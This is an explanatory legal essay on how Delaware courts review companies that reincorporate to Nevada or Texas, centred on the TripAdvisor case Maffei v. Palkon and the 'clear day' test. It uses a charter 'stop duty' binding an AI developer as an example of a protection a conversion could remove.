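# Court review of reincorporations that remove stockholder protections after Palkon v. Maffei

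## How a company changes its legal home and how Delaware courts review the decision

Reincorporation changes the state or country under whose corporate law a company exists. The company keeps its offices, staff and customers, but a new body of law governs relations among its directors, officers and stockholders. It usually also gets a new charter, the certificate of incorporation that ranks above its other governing documents. The move is often called a "redomestication" in court papers.

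Delaware is the usual legal home of large American companies, so its courts hear most of the disputes about leaving the state. In *Gregory B. Maffei v. Dennis Palkon* (2025), the Delaware Supreme Court applied its most lenient standard of review to the travel company TripAdvisor's planned move to Nevada, because the insiders stood to gain only protection from hypothetical lawsuits. The case was about stockholders' right to sue, and it did not decide what happens when the new charter omits a protection that the old one contains.

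The question matters most for entrenched charter rights, which the company can amend only with more than an ordinary majority or with a particular holder's consent. For example, a charter could entrench a stop duty, which would require an AI developer to halt training or release of a model when a stated condition is met, such as a failed safety test. If the developer can become a Nevada company by an ordinary majority vote and adopt a charter without the duty, entrenchment may do little to protect the duty.

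### The internal affairs doctrine

American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, wherever the company does business. Internal affairs include directors' and officers' duties, stockholders' voting rights and the suits stockholders can bring. The rule does not cover dealings with outsiders, so a Delaware charter does not exempt a company from California employment law.

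TripAdvisor has its headquarters in Massachusetts, and its parent, Liberty TripAdvisor, has its headquarters in Colorado. But both were Delaware corporations, so Delaware law determined what their directors owed to stockholders.

A company can therefore swap one set of internal rules for another without physically moving. Some people regard this as healthy competition between states, and others as a race to the bottom in stockholder protection. The Delaware Supreme Court acknowledged that debate but did not take a side, treating the standard of review as the only issue before it.

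### A conversion, step by step

Section 266 of Delaware's corporation statute lets a company become an entity of another state without a merger. The procedure, as amended in 2022, has four steps.

1. The board adopts a resolution that approves the conversion, names the type of entity the company will become and recommends that stockholders approve it. The board can also adopt a plan of conversion and attach the charter that the company will have in its new state.
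2. The company gives every stockholder at least 20 days' notice of a meeting, including holders of nonvoting stock. The conversion passes if a majority of the outstanding shares entitled to vote are cast in favor.
3. The company files a certificate of conversion with Delaware's Secretary of State. It certifies that it obtained the necessary approval, and it agrees that claimants can still serve it with process in Delaware over obligations from its time as a Delaware corporation.
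4. When the certificate takes effect, the company ceases to exist as a Delaware corporation. Delaware law treats it as the same entity, with the same property and debts, but the new state's law and the new charter now govern its internal affairs.

The second step requires a majority of all outstanding votes, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If some shares carry extra votes, one holder may be able to approve the conversion alone, even without having invested most of the money. Approval does not always require a physical meeting. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved from Delaware to Texas by written consent, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The State of US Reincorporations*.

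The Delaware Code previously required all outstanding shares, voting and nonvoting, to approve a conversion, so a single holdout could stop it. Companies that wanted to leave could instead merge into a shell company in the new state, which did not require unanimity. Section 11 of the Delaware General Assembly's *Delaware SB273* (2022) replaced "all" with "a majority of the" and limited the vote to shares entitled to vote. The lower threshold applies to conversions that a board approved on or after August 1, 2022, according to DiVincenzo and Darby's *Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law in 2022* (2022). A year later, the legislature also lowered the threshold from unanimity to a majority for moves to another country, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Drafting of Corporate and M&A Documents for 2023 Delaware General Corporation Law* (2023).

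In return, the 2022 amendments let a stockholder who objects to a conversion ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's trial court for corporate disputes, to appraise the shares and order payment of their value in cash. DiVincenzo and Darby note that the statute's "market-out" exception also applies to conversions, and it generally excludes holders of publicly traded shares, who can sell on the market. The exception covered TripAdvisor's stockholders but probably would not cover those of a private AI developer.

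Stockholders who approve a plan of conversion also approve the new charter attached to it. That single vote can remove entrenched rights without a proposal to delete them from the old charter, because the old charter stops governing. Whether a supermajority clause prevents this depends on its wording and date.

### The three standards of review

Delaware judges apply two tests to corporate acts, an approach that dates to a 1931 article by the law professor Adolf Berle. They ask first whether the company had the power to act and used it properly, and then whether the people exercising that power fulfilled their duties to stockholders. A company that follows section 266 correctly can therefore still fail the second test. TripAdvisor's directors argued that the legislature, by reducing the required vote to a bare majority, had chosen to let controlled companies leave without minority support.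 In the trial-court decision, *Palkon v. Maffei* (2024), Vice Chancellor Laster replied that this argument addressed only the first test. The Delaware Supreme Court later reversed him on which standard of review applied to the second test, but not on the content of the standards.

By default, Delaware courts review a board's decision under the business judgment rule. The court presumes that the directors acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the honest belief that they were serving the company. Unless the challenger rebuts that presumption, the court must uphold the decision if any rational business purpose could explain it, even if the judge thinks the decision was poor.

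Enhanced scrutiny, the intermediate standard, puts the burden on directors to show that they pursued a legitimate end by reasonable means. A good-faith belief is not enough without a reasonable basis. Courts developed this standard in a series of 1980s cases about resisting takeovers, selling companies and interfering with contested board elections. Laster explains that in all these cases the situation could subtly sway even independent directors, and the directors' action intruded on matters where stockholders had their own rights. Neither side in the TripAdvisor appeal argued for this standard, but it is a stronger candidate when a conversion removes voting or consent rights.

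Under entire fairness, the strictest standard, defendants must prove both fair dealing and fair price. Fair dealing covers the process: who started the transaction and when, how the parties negotiated it, what directors and stockholders learned, and how they came to approve it. The transaction must be objectively fair, so an honest belief in its fairness is not a defense. Nobody pays a price in a conversion, so Laster returned to an older formulation, which asks whether minority stockholders end up with at least the substantial equivalent in value of what they had before. A court can apply that test to stockholder rights as well as to cash, though the value of those rights would be difficult to quantify.

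The choice between these standards often determines the outcome, largely for procedural reasons. Defendants usually begin by moving to dismiss, before either side has gathered evidence, and the judge takes the complaint's factual allegations as true at that stage. If the business judgment rule applies, the complaint must allege facts that support an inference of disloyalty or lack of care, and many suits end there. If entire fairness applies and the complaint makes unfairness reasonably conceivable, the defendants must prove fairness, which they cannot do on a motion to dismiss. The case then proceeds to discovery, which is expensive and creates pressure to settle.

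Liberty TripAdvisor's management told its board in March 2023 that defendants in entire fairness cases often struggle to win at the preliminary stages, and that its affiliate Liberty Media and related businesses had faced at least eight stockholder suits in Delaware since 2012. Defendants can still win under this standard. The Delaware Supreme Court pointed out that entire fairness does not demand perfection, even in a transaction with a controller.

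### Controlling stockholders

A controlling stockholder has enough voting power or influence to direct the company, which is possible without owning a majority of the shares. Gregory Maffei held shares with 43 percent of the votes at Liberty TripAdvisor, which held 56 percent of the votes at TripAdvisor but only about 21 percent of the economic interest. For purposes of the appeal, the defendants accepted that Maffei controlled both companies.

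Stockholders can generally vote in their own self-interest, but a controller has less freedom because it owes duties to the other stockholders when it uses its control. The Delaware Supreme Court explained that a conflicted controller's influence may compromise both the board and the disinterested stockholders, the two decision-makers to which courts normally defer. A controller's presence triggers entire fairness review only if the controller also receives a benefit from the transaction that the other stockholders do not share proportionately.

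### Economic, governance and litigation rights

Lawyers often say that stockholders can do three things: sell, vote and sue. Laster treats each as the label for a wider category.

- Economic rights concern money. An example is the right to a proportional share of any dividend the board declares.
- Governance rights concern decisions, such as the right to vote in the election of directors.
- Litigation rights concern enforcement. A stockholder can sue directors who breach their duties, for instance, or obtain the company records needed to prepare such a suit.

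Laster argued that the first two categories mean little without the third, since directors could ignore a voting right that no court would enforce, and that "without legal protection, an investor's capital becomes a gift." To some extent, the third also depends on the first two, because a stockholder with full access to the courts cannot enforce a right that the new charter no longer contains. The danger for a stop duty is that the new charter will omit it, and stronger litigation rights would not prevent that.

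### What Nevada law changes

Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. DiVincenzo and Darby list other exceptions, including bad faith, intentional misconduct and transactions from which the director drew an improper personal benefit. Since 2022, Delaware companies have been able to give certain senior officers a narrower version of this protection, under which they remain liable for carelessness when the company sues them or a stockholder sues on its behalf.

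In Nevada, by contrast, directors and officers owe no damages for a breach of duty unless it involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. This protection covers the duty of loyalty as well as the duty of care, and it applies automatically unless the company's articles provide for greater liability. Nevada also has no entire fairness test. TripAdvisor's management told its board that Nevada's statutory business judgment rule is the sole standard for fiduciary claims against directors and officers, even when the challenged deal is with a controlling stockholder.

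Suppose a controller sells the company a building at an inflated price and the board agrees with little scrutiny. In Delaware, without protective approvals, the defendants would have to prove that the sale was fair. In Nevada, the plaintiff would have to rebut the presumption in the directors' favor and then prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law.

The plaintiffs and the State of Nevada disagreed about how much the two regimes differ in practice. The plaintiffs called Nevada a no-liability haven. In a brief filed in the appeal, Nevada called that an academic exaggeration and argued that its law still reaches most self-dealing, because most self-dealing is intentional. That seems right for blatant cases. It is less reassuring where a conflict biased the directors' judgment but nobody can prove what they intended, and the burden of proof matters most in those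 cases.

Moving to Nevada has drawbacks for companies too. TripAdvisor's managers warned the board that Nevada has less case law and judges with less experience of corporate disputes, which could make outcomes harder to predict. They also warned that some investors might avoid the company.

### How many companies are leaving

Not many, though the number has become hard to ignore. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counts 33 public companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware between January 1, 2024 and July 1, 2026, mostly for Nevada or Texas. Smaller companies push the total higher: Daily Journal's *The race for corporate America*, published in mid-2026, reports 13 moves from Delaware to Nevada so far that year, after 20 to 25 in 2025. On the Texas side, Law360's *More Companies Look To Leave Delaware For Texas In 2026* (2026) found that 17 Delaware companies had sought to move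 during the proxy season to that point, and that investors had approved 11 of the proposals. More than half of American public companies remain in Delaware, according to Taft's *Is the Reincorporation of Public Companies Away From Delaware (DEXIT) a Thing?*

Companies rarely give litigation as their only reason for reincorporating. Among existing companies that put a reincorporation to a vote in the second half of 2025, 81 percent cited the legal environment, 50 percent cited Delaware's taxes and fees, and 38 percent cited litigation risk, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2026). These categories overlap, and "legal environment" may partly be a milder term for litigation risk.

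The law firm Foley & Lardner looked at the public companies that proposed to leave Delaware between January 2024 and March 2026. Most were technology businesses, some of them in AI, that had a controlling stockholder or a founder still in charge.

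## The TripAdvisor ruling and the idea of a non-ratable benefit

TripAdvisor also had a controlling stockholder, and its plan to leave Delaware produced the leading case on how the state's courts review a reincorporation. It planned to become a Nevada corporation at the same time as its parent, Liberty TripAdvisor. Maffei, the parent's chief executive and chairman, owned some of the parent's shares that carried ten votes each, and the parent owned all of TripAdvisor's ten-vote shares. These holdings gave him control of TripAdvisor, although other people had put up most of the money.

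### How the boards and stockholders decided

TripAdvisor's directors first discussed reincorporating in Nevada in November 2022, according to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025). Management told them that Nevada offered directors and officers more protection against personal liability, specialized business courts, and lower taxes and fees. In March 2023 managers repeated that the move would reduce the risk of expensive lawsuits, but warned that moving both companies at once could prompt speculation about future transactions. The board approved the move after that discussion.

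Liberty TripAdvisor's managers were blunter, telling their board that recent Delaware rulings had "increasingly emboldened" plaintiffs' law firms and that insurers often argue that their policies do not cover claims of disloyalty. One advantage they listed was that Nevada does not require directors to get the best price reasonably available when they sell the company. They also correctly predicted that stockholders would sue, accusing the directors of letting a controller exploit Nevada law for his own ends. The directors approved the conversion by unanimous written consent on April 5, 2023.

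Both companies told their stockholders how the move would affect liability before the stockholders voted in June 2023. Assuming that Maffei and Liberty TripAdvisor cast all their votes in favor, only 5.4 percent of TripAdvisor's minority stockholders and 30.4 percent of Liberty TripAdvisor's supported the move. Both proposals still passed. Neither board had made the move conditional on approval by the minority stockholders or by a committee of independent directors.

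Two stockholders, Dennis Palkon and Herbert Williamson, had sued in April. The companies agreed to hold the votes but not to complete the conversions while the case was pending.

### Laster's argument in outline

A non-ratable benefit is a gain that a director or controlling stockholder receives from a transaction and that the other stockholders do not share proportionally. The simplest example is a contract in which a company buys something from its controller. A merger can also produce one, even if every stockholder receives the same price. In one case, the plaintiffs alleged that the asset manager Brookfield stood to earn $130 million in management fees as a result of a merger.

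No one was paid in the TripAdvisor conversions, so the plaintiffs had to argue that the change of law was itself the non-ratable benefit. Vice Chancellor Laster accepted their theory in February 2024.

1. A fall in the risk of liability is a benefit.
2. The directors and the controller receive that benefit, and the other stockholders do not.
3. The benefit is material, meaning that it is large enough to matter to the people who receive it.
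4. A fair transaction must leave stockholders with at least the "substantial equivalent" of what they had, and shares with weaker litigation rights may fall short.

The first three premises lead to entire fairness review, and the fourth is the basis on which the plaintiffs could win under it. Laster was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so he needed to find only that the plaintiffs' version was reasonably conceivable. He did not decide that Nevada law protects directors more than Delaware law does. The defendants could have tried to prove later that the two states' laws were equivalent, and the business judgment rule would have applied if they had succeeded.

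### Whether protection from future lawsuits is a benefit

The defendants argued that protection from liability counts only if the conduct that could create the liability has already happened. Laster thought this would make Delaware law "piteously naive". He compared the protection to insurance, which people buy before any of the losses it covers have occurred because protection against future losses has value.

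He then imagined an insurer that could tighten the conditions for payment whenever it liked. Each time it did, its customers' coverage would lose value and the insurer would gain, even if nobody had yet made a claim. He compared the stockholders to the customers and the directors to the insurer. When the law makes it harder to recover for wrongdoing, the stockholders' right to sue is worth less, and the people who would have had to pay are better off.

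His second example was stock options. An option to buy a share at today's market price would earn nothing if the holder exercised it today, but executives still ask for such options as part of their pay because the price may rise.

In their *Appellants' Reply Brief* (Shannon, Belger, Levy and colleagues, 2024), the defendants answered that an option has immediate value and can be turned into money. Maffei, they argued, would gain only if the companies moved to Nevada and then entered into an unfair deal that favored him, and if he then defeated a lawsuit that would have succeeded in Delaware. On this view, any benefit would come from the later deal, which a court should review only if it happened.

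This reply works better against the options example than against the insurance one. A fire policy is worth something from the first day, even though the homeowner usually cannot sell it and it pays out only after a chain of unlikely events. The defendants' lawyers also conceded much of the point when they discussed policies that companies buy for their directors. They wrote that insurance protecting a director's personal assets is "obviously a benefit to the fiduciary."

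The Delaware Supreme Court held that protection from future lawsuits is not automatically a non-ratable benefit, but it did not treat that protection as worthless. The rest of its reasoning concerned how much the protection was worth to the people who received it.

### Whether only the insiders receive it

On the second premise, Laster reasoned that weaker litigation rights transfer value from potential plaintiffs to potential defendants. He compared this to a change in dividend rights. If a company altered its shares so that only those held by directors could receive dividends, the directors would gain at once, even if the board had not declared a dividend and might not for years.

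The best objection to treating protection from lawsuits as a non-ratable benefit is that all stockholders share some of the gains from fewer lawsuits. The company spends less on defending itself, and it may recruit good managers more easily if the job carries less personal risk. The defendants relied on recruitment and on Nevada's lower taxes. Laster replied that the tax savings looked immaterial for companies of this size, and that easier recruitment just resulted from the reduced exposure to litigation.

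His answer on recruitment seems incomplete, because stockholders can profit from easier recruitment even if it is a consequence of reduced liability. But this objection does not defeat the premise. Maffei and the outside stockholders would all receive their share of the savings and give up claims they might have brought. Those claims are worth little to Maffei, because he would be suing himself, and he would also be less likely to have to pay damages.

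The defendants had stronger support in *Williams v. Geier*, a 1996 Delaware Supreme Court decision. The company had amended its charter to give long-term stockholders extra votes. The rule was the same for everyone, but it strengthened a controlling family that was unlikely to sell. The court found no non-ratable benefit and applied the business judgment rule. Laster criticized that reasoning as formalistic, because a controller and outside investors are in different positions and a rule that treats them alike can still favor the controller.

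The Delaware Supreme Court did not adopt this criticism in the TripAdvisor appeal. It relied on *Williams* for the point that a controller can end up in a better position after a transaction without having received a non-ratable benefit. A plaintiff therefore has to identify what the controller gained, and a general improvement in the controller's position is not enough.

### Whether the benefit is material

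The two courts agreed that a benefit must be material to trigger entire fairness in a case like this one. A benefit is usually material to a director if, given the director's finances, it is important enough that the director probably could not act without being influenced by it. The Delaware Supreme Court also applied a materiality requirement to the controller. In a 2024 case about the dating company Match Group, it had described the trigger for controllers simply as a non-ratable benefit, so the TripAdvisor ruling arguably made these cases harder for plaintiffs.

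Laster found it easy to infer that the added protection from lawsuits was material to the insiders. Management had promoted the move as a way to reduce litigation risk, the directors had discussed that risk and past lawsuits, and both companies had then cited the lower risk to stockholders as a reason to vote yes. If the insiders thought the protection justified moving two public companies, a judge could reasonably infer at this early stage that it mattered to them.

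The justices gave much more weight to timing. The plaintiffs had not identified any claim that the move would impair or any particular transaction that would follow it, and the court held that this "weighs heavily" against materiality. Laster had read the earlier cases as depending on the size of the benefit and had called a distinction based on timing arbitrary. The justices saw no need to choose between size and timing, since timing helps to show how large a benefit is. In their reading, Delaware courts had applied entire fairness when insiders escaped liability for past conduct, and had been much more lenient when insiders only reduced their exposure to future claims.

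#### The comparison with insurance and exculpation clauses

The court's most practical argument was that Delaware companies routinely reduce their directors' future liability. Many have an exculpation clause in their charter, which excuses directors from damages for carelessness. Companies also agree to reimburse directors for legal costs, and almost every public company buys liability insurance. Some of that insurance, called "Side A" coverage, pays directors even when the company cannot reimburse them. If any reduction in future liability triggered entire fairness, a board that bought such a policy would have to prove in court that the purchase was fair.

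This argument shows that Laster's first two premises are not enough without a demanding test of materiality. A move to Nevada belongs less clearly with these routine protections, because Delaware's exculpation clauses cover only carelessness, while Nevada's protection extends to disloyalty. The justices pointed out, however, that Nevada does not excuse disloyalty completely.

Stockholders also usually approve exculpation clauses. Laster saw a possible problem when the directors who recommend a clause also supply the votes to pass it, as Maffei and Liberty TripAdvisor did with the conversions. He wrote that no Delaware decision had directly addressed this situation, and he thought the cases that seemed to settle the matter relied on precedents about a different issue.

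A stockholder who sues an insured director can still win, and the insurer pays, but under Nevada law the same stockholder may have no claim at all. The plaintiffs made this point and argued that insurance mainly helps the company and its stockholders. The defendants' lawyers called the distinction "too facile", pointing out that insurance also spares directors from paying, even for disloyalty, and that the company pays the premium. In 2021 the Delaware Supreme Court had upheld insurance coverage for breaches of the duty of loyalty.

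The plaintiffs better describe what stockholders lose. But materiality concerns what the insiders gain, and a director who pays nothing because of insurance is in much the same position as one who pays nothing because of Nevada law. The comparison with insurance therefore helps the defendants on materiality, although their own board papers weaken it. Liberty TripAdvisor's managers had told the directors that insurers often dispute coverage for disloyalty, so Nevada law offered protection that the directors could not count on from a policy.

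#### How speculative the next lawsuit was

The plaintiffs could also have relied on how often the companies were sued. Of the eight Delaware lawsuits against Liberty Media and related companies since 2012, five came in the last five years. People who are sued that often can expect another lawsuit even if they cannot say what it will be about. According to the defense, the plaintiffs did argue that Maffei had a history of breaching his duties. The defense answered that a court could not create a special rule for one man based on settlements in other cases. The justices mentioned the eight lawsuits in setting out the facts but did not discuss them in assessing materiality.

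The Delaware Supreme Court compared the plaintiffs' theory to the hypothetical disputes that courts routinely refuse to decide. In *Stroud v. Milliken Enterprises* (1989), for example, it declined to rule on a proposed notice for a stockholder meeting because the facts were not yet settled. A plaintiff must likewise show an actual or imminent injury to have standing to sue. The court concluded that a distinction based on timing is familiar and easy for courts to apply.

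The comparison is imperfect because the TripAdvisor boards had approved the conversions and the stockholders had voted, so there was a real dispute about a completed decision. Only the value of the benefit was uncertain. Laster meant his option example to show that something can have value now even though its payoff depends on the future.

The court's conclusion is easier to defend as a judgment about motive. Protection from a lawsuit that may never come is less likely to distort a director's decision than the chance to end one already filed. At oral argument, the plaintiffs' lawyer conceded that it was "a close call" whether the benefit of moving to Nevada was enough by itself to make a director conflicted. He thought the case against the controller was stronger. That seems right, because a controller can influence which transactions the company makes after the move and may be on the other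 side of them.

### Whether stockholders keep the substantial equivalent

Laster's fourth premise concerned fairness. Before the move, each share came with the litigation rights that Delaware law provides, and afterward it would come with a plausibly weaker set. He also thought the process looked unfair, since nobody had bargained on behalf of the minority stockholders and most of them had rejected the outcome.

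The defendants asked how a court could judge whether a price was fair when there was no price. Laster pointed out that the same is true when stockholders exchange their shares for shares in another company, and Delaware courts have reviewed such mergers for entire fairness. If the two companies had been private, their stockholders would also have had a statutory right to an appraisal after the conversion, and a judge would have had to value the shares, however difficult that was.

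#### Litigation rights as "first-class rights"

To explain why weaker litigation rights should count, Laster compared them with economic and governance rights. He imagined a merger that gave TripAdvisor the right to buy back its low-vote shares at any time for 20 percent more than their value on the day of the merger. If the company's value then rose by more than 20 percent, Maffei could have TripAdvisor buy the shares for less than they were worth, and Liberty TripAdvisor would own a larger part of a more valuable business. Laster then imagined a merger that took away the low-vote shares' voting rights. He thought entire fairness would obviously apply to both mergers.

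He argued that litigation rights deserve the same treatment because the other rights depend on them, and he called them "first-class rights." He also argued that if controllers could weaken investors' protection by changing a company's legal home, investors would demand higher returns, and Delaware companies would find it more expensive to raise money.

Texas has since shown how much a litigation right can matter. In *Texas, Delaware, and the New Controller Primacy*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professor Christine Hurt describes a Texas statute that lets public companies bar stockholders who own less than 3 percent of the shares from suing on the company's behalf. When Tesla adopted that threshold, a 3 percent stake was worth $32.5 billion, and the only unaffiliated stockholder large enough to sue was the fund manager Vanguard. Hurt argues that such a limit has the same effect as abolishing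 directors' duties, including the duty of loyalty, because large institutions do not bring these suits.

The Delaware Supreme Court did not deny that litigation rights are important. It objected to looking at them in isolation.

#### Comparing one state's law with another's

The justices reasoned that a fair comparison would have to cover each state's whole system of corporate law. That system includes the judges' experience, the amount of case law, investors' familiarity with the rules, how the legislature updates the statute, how well the filing office works, and whether there are enough specialist lawyers. Some states also allow juries and punitive damages in corporate cases, which the Court of Chancery generally does not. All of these can change over time, and the justices thought courts were poorly equipped to put a value on the difference between states. They also doubted Laster's suggestion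 that stock prices could isolate that value.

The justices also considered comity, the respect that one state's courts show for another state's laws. Delaware judges who called a move to Nevada unfair would in effect be judging the choices of Nevada's legislature. The State of Nevada had warned that strict review would act as an "exit tax" on companies and would ultimately hurt Delaware. The justices said that comity supported the result they had reached on other grounds, but was not an independent reason to reverse Laster.

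Laster had tried to address this concern in advance. He wrote that his reasoning would apply equally if a Delaware corporation became a Delaware limited liability company whose governing agreement abolished directors' duties. No other state's law would be involved then, but the stockholders' loss could be just as great. The plaintiffs similarly argued that comity does not excuse a controller from compensating other stockholders for value it has taken from them.

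These replies are persuasive against the argument from respect, but they do not solve the problem of measurement. According to Hurt, scholars have argued that moves to states with low liability reduce shareholder value because sophisticated investors avoid the companies that make them. However, Laster himself cited research that casts doubt on whether investors price governance terms accurately when a company goes public. If investors misjudge those terms, the stock price may not reflect how much a change of law has cost them.

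Difficulty in measuring a benefit is still a weak reason to presume that a transaction was fair. Under entire fairness, the defendants carry the burden of proof, so uncertainty about value would normally count against them. The court avoided that result because it had already found no material benefit to the insiders, so its decision depends mainly on the third premise.

### What the court held

Justice Karen Valihura wrote the opinion of February 4, 2025 for a panel of all five justices. The appeal was interlocutory, meaning that the court heard it before the case below had finished. Laster had declined to recommend the appeal, but the Delaware Supreme Court accepted it in April 2024 because it thought companies would benefit from certainty about the standard of review.

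In December 2024 the companies announced a merger that would leave TripAdvisor without a controlling stockholder, and the plaintiffs asked the court to dismiss the appeal as moot. The justices refused because the merger had not yet happened and the plaintiffs also had claims against the directors.

The holding is narrow. The plaintiffs did not allege that the boards chose to move because they wanted to avoid existing or threatened litigation, or that the boards had a particular transaction in mind. The court held that without such allegations the plaintiffs had failed to plead a material, non-ratable benefit to either Maffei or the directors, so the business judgment rule applied. The missing allegations were significant because, according to the defense, the plaintiffs had received board papers about possible strategic transactions before they filed the final version of the complaint.

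The court did not decide whether Nevada law is weaker for stockholders or whether the conversions were fair. It also left open whether a different standard applies to insiders who take steps toward a disloyal transaction before the move and complete it afterward. Cleary Gottlieb's *No Exit Tax* (2025) describes the decision as protecting conversions made when nobody has asserted or threatened a claim against the insiders and the move would not free them from any other serious risk. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancery Court and Applies Business Judgment Review* says it is unclear how far the timing argument will help controllers outside reincorporation.

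A Delaware law known as SB 21, enacted seven weeks after the ruling, may also have weakened the materiality requirement. It defines a controlling stockholder transaction to include one that gives the controller a benefit "not shared with the corporation's stockholders generally," without mentioning materiality. The definition's effect on the TripAdvisor ruling is unsettled.

The plaintiffs complained of losing protections that come from Delaware's statute and case law. They did not allege that the conversions removed an entrenched charter clause, and the court's reasoning about timing does not transfer easily to such a clause. A stop duty binds an AI developer until the conversion takes effect, and if the new charter omits it, the duty ends that day. A judge could also see that the clause is gone without ranking Nevada's legal system against Delaware's.

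But the plaintiffs would still need to show that the directors or the controller gained something material that other stockholders did not share. If the developer became more valuable because it no longer had to stop, every stockholder would gain in proportion to their shares, so the loss of the duty alone would not establish a non-ratable benefit.

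## When a reincorporation is made on a clear day

The TripAdvisor defendants won because the plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone had brought or threatened a claim against the insiders, or that the insiders had a particular later transaction in mind. The Delaware Supreme Court therefore thought that the boards had acted on a "clear day". On a clear day, directors can usually move a company to a state that protects them better without having to prove that the move is fair.

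The phrase "clear day" comes from fights over corporate control. Delaware judges have upheld bylaws that require stockholders to give early notice of their board nominees when the directors adopted the rule before a contest was imminent. They are more suspicious once a challenger has appeared. In 2023 the Delaware Supreme Court wrote that for a board in that position "the skies were cloudy, and it was raining."

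### What the test asks

The justices worded the test in two ways. In their holding, the test is the boards' purpose, namely whether they reincorporated to avoid existing or threatened litigation or in contemplation of a particular transaction. In an earlier passage, the test is the reincorporation's effect, namely whether it would impair any particular claim or be followed by any particular transaction.

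The two versions usually give the same answer, but they can differ when directors have done something wrong and nobody else has noticed. No one has threatened to sue, so the day looks clear from outside, but the directors know of a claim that reincorporating could weaken. A court should probably not treat that day as clear, because the justices were worried about "existing potential liabilities" from past conduct, and a potential liability exists from the moment of the misconduct. A plaintiff would still have to find out about the misconduct and show that the directors knew about it.

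The opinion also leaves some doubt about which day has to be clear. The justices asked why the boards had made their decisions, which suggests the date of approval, but they also warned about steps insiders take at any time before the company changes state. The move can come long after the approval. TripAdvisor's boards approved their conversions in spring 2023, and the company was still in Delaware at the end of March 2025.

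A clear day is not a complete defense, since the justices said only that the absence of these allegations weighs heavily against finding a material benefit. In theory, a large enough protection from future claims could still trigger entire fairness review, though the justices gave no example of one.

### Cases about future protection

The justices drew the test from earlier Court of Chancery decisions, several of which involved days that were not especially clear.

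In *Orloff v. Shulman* (2005), a stockholder sued for company records in January 2004. Two months later, the board adopted a clause shielding directors from liability for carelessness and a bylaw under which the company would pay legal fees as a case proceeded. The plaintiffs said the directors knew they were about to be sued, but the judge rejected the challenge to both measures.

In *Underbrink v. Warrior Energy Services* (2008), former directors wanted the company to pay their legal fees under a bylaw they had adopted while in office. The company refused, arguing that they had known they were targets when they adopted it. The judge found that they had faced at most an imminent threat, because they were not named in the Texas lawsuit until later. He applied the business judgment rule and upheld the bylaw.

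A stockholder in *Sutherland v. Sutherland* (2010) had also sued for records before the company adopted an exculpation clause. The judge held that adopting the clause was not wrongful, even if the directors recognized that it might benefit them personally.

These directors were not safe from litigation, but their measures survived largely because the protection they gave was limited. By statute, a Delaware exculpation clause cannot cover conduct from before it took effect, and a bylaw on legal fees pays for a defense without removing the claim. The cases therefore support a rule based on how much a measure protects directors at least as well as one based on when it was adopted. A plaintiff who relies only on a pending request for records will have difficulty overcoming these cases.

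### Cases about past conduct

Courts have been much stricter when insiders tried to escape claims that already existed.

In *Bamford v. Penfold* (2022), a controller named Manheim, who faced claims that he had been disloyal, tried to adopt a provision excusing past and future breaches. Its terms protected everyone it covered equally, but only Manheim had misconduct to worry about, so the judge treated him as the real beneficiary and applied entire fairness. The judge's second reason, that the provision excused disloyalty, makes a move to Nevada harder to defend.

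*Harris v. Harris* (2023) is the closest precedent because the challenged transaction was itself a reincorporation. The insiders merged a Delaware company into a New Jersey one. Stockholders had possible claims on the company's behalf to recover pay and benefits that had gone to a director and some advisers. The merger would end the stockholders' standing to bring those claims, as the advisers expected. The judge found that this could give the insiders a unique benefit. Laster had relied on *Harris* in the TripAdvisor case, but the Delaware Supreme Court read it as concerning only existing claims.

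The facts of *Riverstone* (2016) were starker. Stockholders accused directors of taking for themselves an opportunity to invest in a business called Invitation Homes, and sued for records. Shortly after the board learned of the investigation, it signed a merger agreement that released the directors from liability over the matter. The judge applied entire fairness because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged four things:

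- The claim was strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss.
- The directors knew about it.
- The possible liability was large enough to matter to them.
- The merger got rid of it.

This is the most useful checklist for a plaintiff trying to show that a reincorporation was not made on a clear day. Stockholders had sued for records in *Orloff*, *Sutherland* and *Riverstone*, but the board's response eliminated the claim being investigated in *Riverstone* alone.

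### Steps taken before the move

All these cases concern things the insiders had already done. In footnote 249, the Delaware Supreme Court considered insiders who prepare a disloyal deal while the company is a Delaware corporation and complete it after the company has left.

The TripAdvisor plaintiffs had not alleged that anyone had taken "articulable, material steps" toward a later transaction. The justices wrote that the standard of review "could be different" if insiders took such steps to further a breach of duty, even if the deal itself happened in another state, but they did not decide the point. They added that Delaware law could still apply to the insiders' conduct, and quoted *Harris* for the principle that Delaware law governs what happened while the company was a Delaware corporation.

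Suppose a controller wants the company to buy his private business for twice its value. Before the company leaves Delaware, he chooses a friendly appraiser and has lawyers draft the contract. The company signs it a week after becoming a Nevada corporation. Stockholders could argue that the conversion deserves strict review because it was part of the plan. They could also sue over the preparations under Delaware law, however a court rules on the conversion.

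The footnote covers only steps that further a breach of duty, so planning a fair deal would not be enough, and a plaintiff may struggle to show that a deal is unfair before its terms exist. A controller can also avoid the footnote by waiting until after the move to plan a deal. Stockholders would then have to rely on Nevada law, even if the controller had hoped all along to do such a deal.

### TripAdvisor's own merger talks

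TripAdvisor nearly became a test of this footnote. In February 2024, while Laster was considering the motion to dismiss, the company announced talks with its parent about going private. It promised that any deal would need approval from both a special committee and the minority stockholders.

Laster asked the lawyers whether the news affected the motion. Both sides asked him to go ahead and decide. Defense counsel said the boards had only agreed to let the parties talk. The plaintiffs' lawyer said there was nothing to react to yet, but warned that an attempt to close the deal as a Nevada corporation might matter.

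The talks came up again that November, when Maffei's comments on another company's earnings call suggested progress. The plaintiffs sent the comments to the justices but maintained that a pending deal was irrelevant to the standard of review. The companies announced their merger on December 19, less than seven weeks before the ruling.

The justices still found a clear day. They did not explain at length why the merger made no difference, but the record suggests three reasons. First, the boards had approved the conversions about ten months before the merger talks became public, and the June 2023 complaint did not connect the conversions to the talks. Second, the plaintiffs had a tactical reason not to argue that the merger mattered, since their theory was that any reduction in liability is a benefit, with or without a deal. Third, the merger would end Maffei's control, so the case was a poor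 example of a controller moving to Nevada to exploit the minority.

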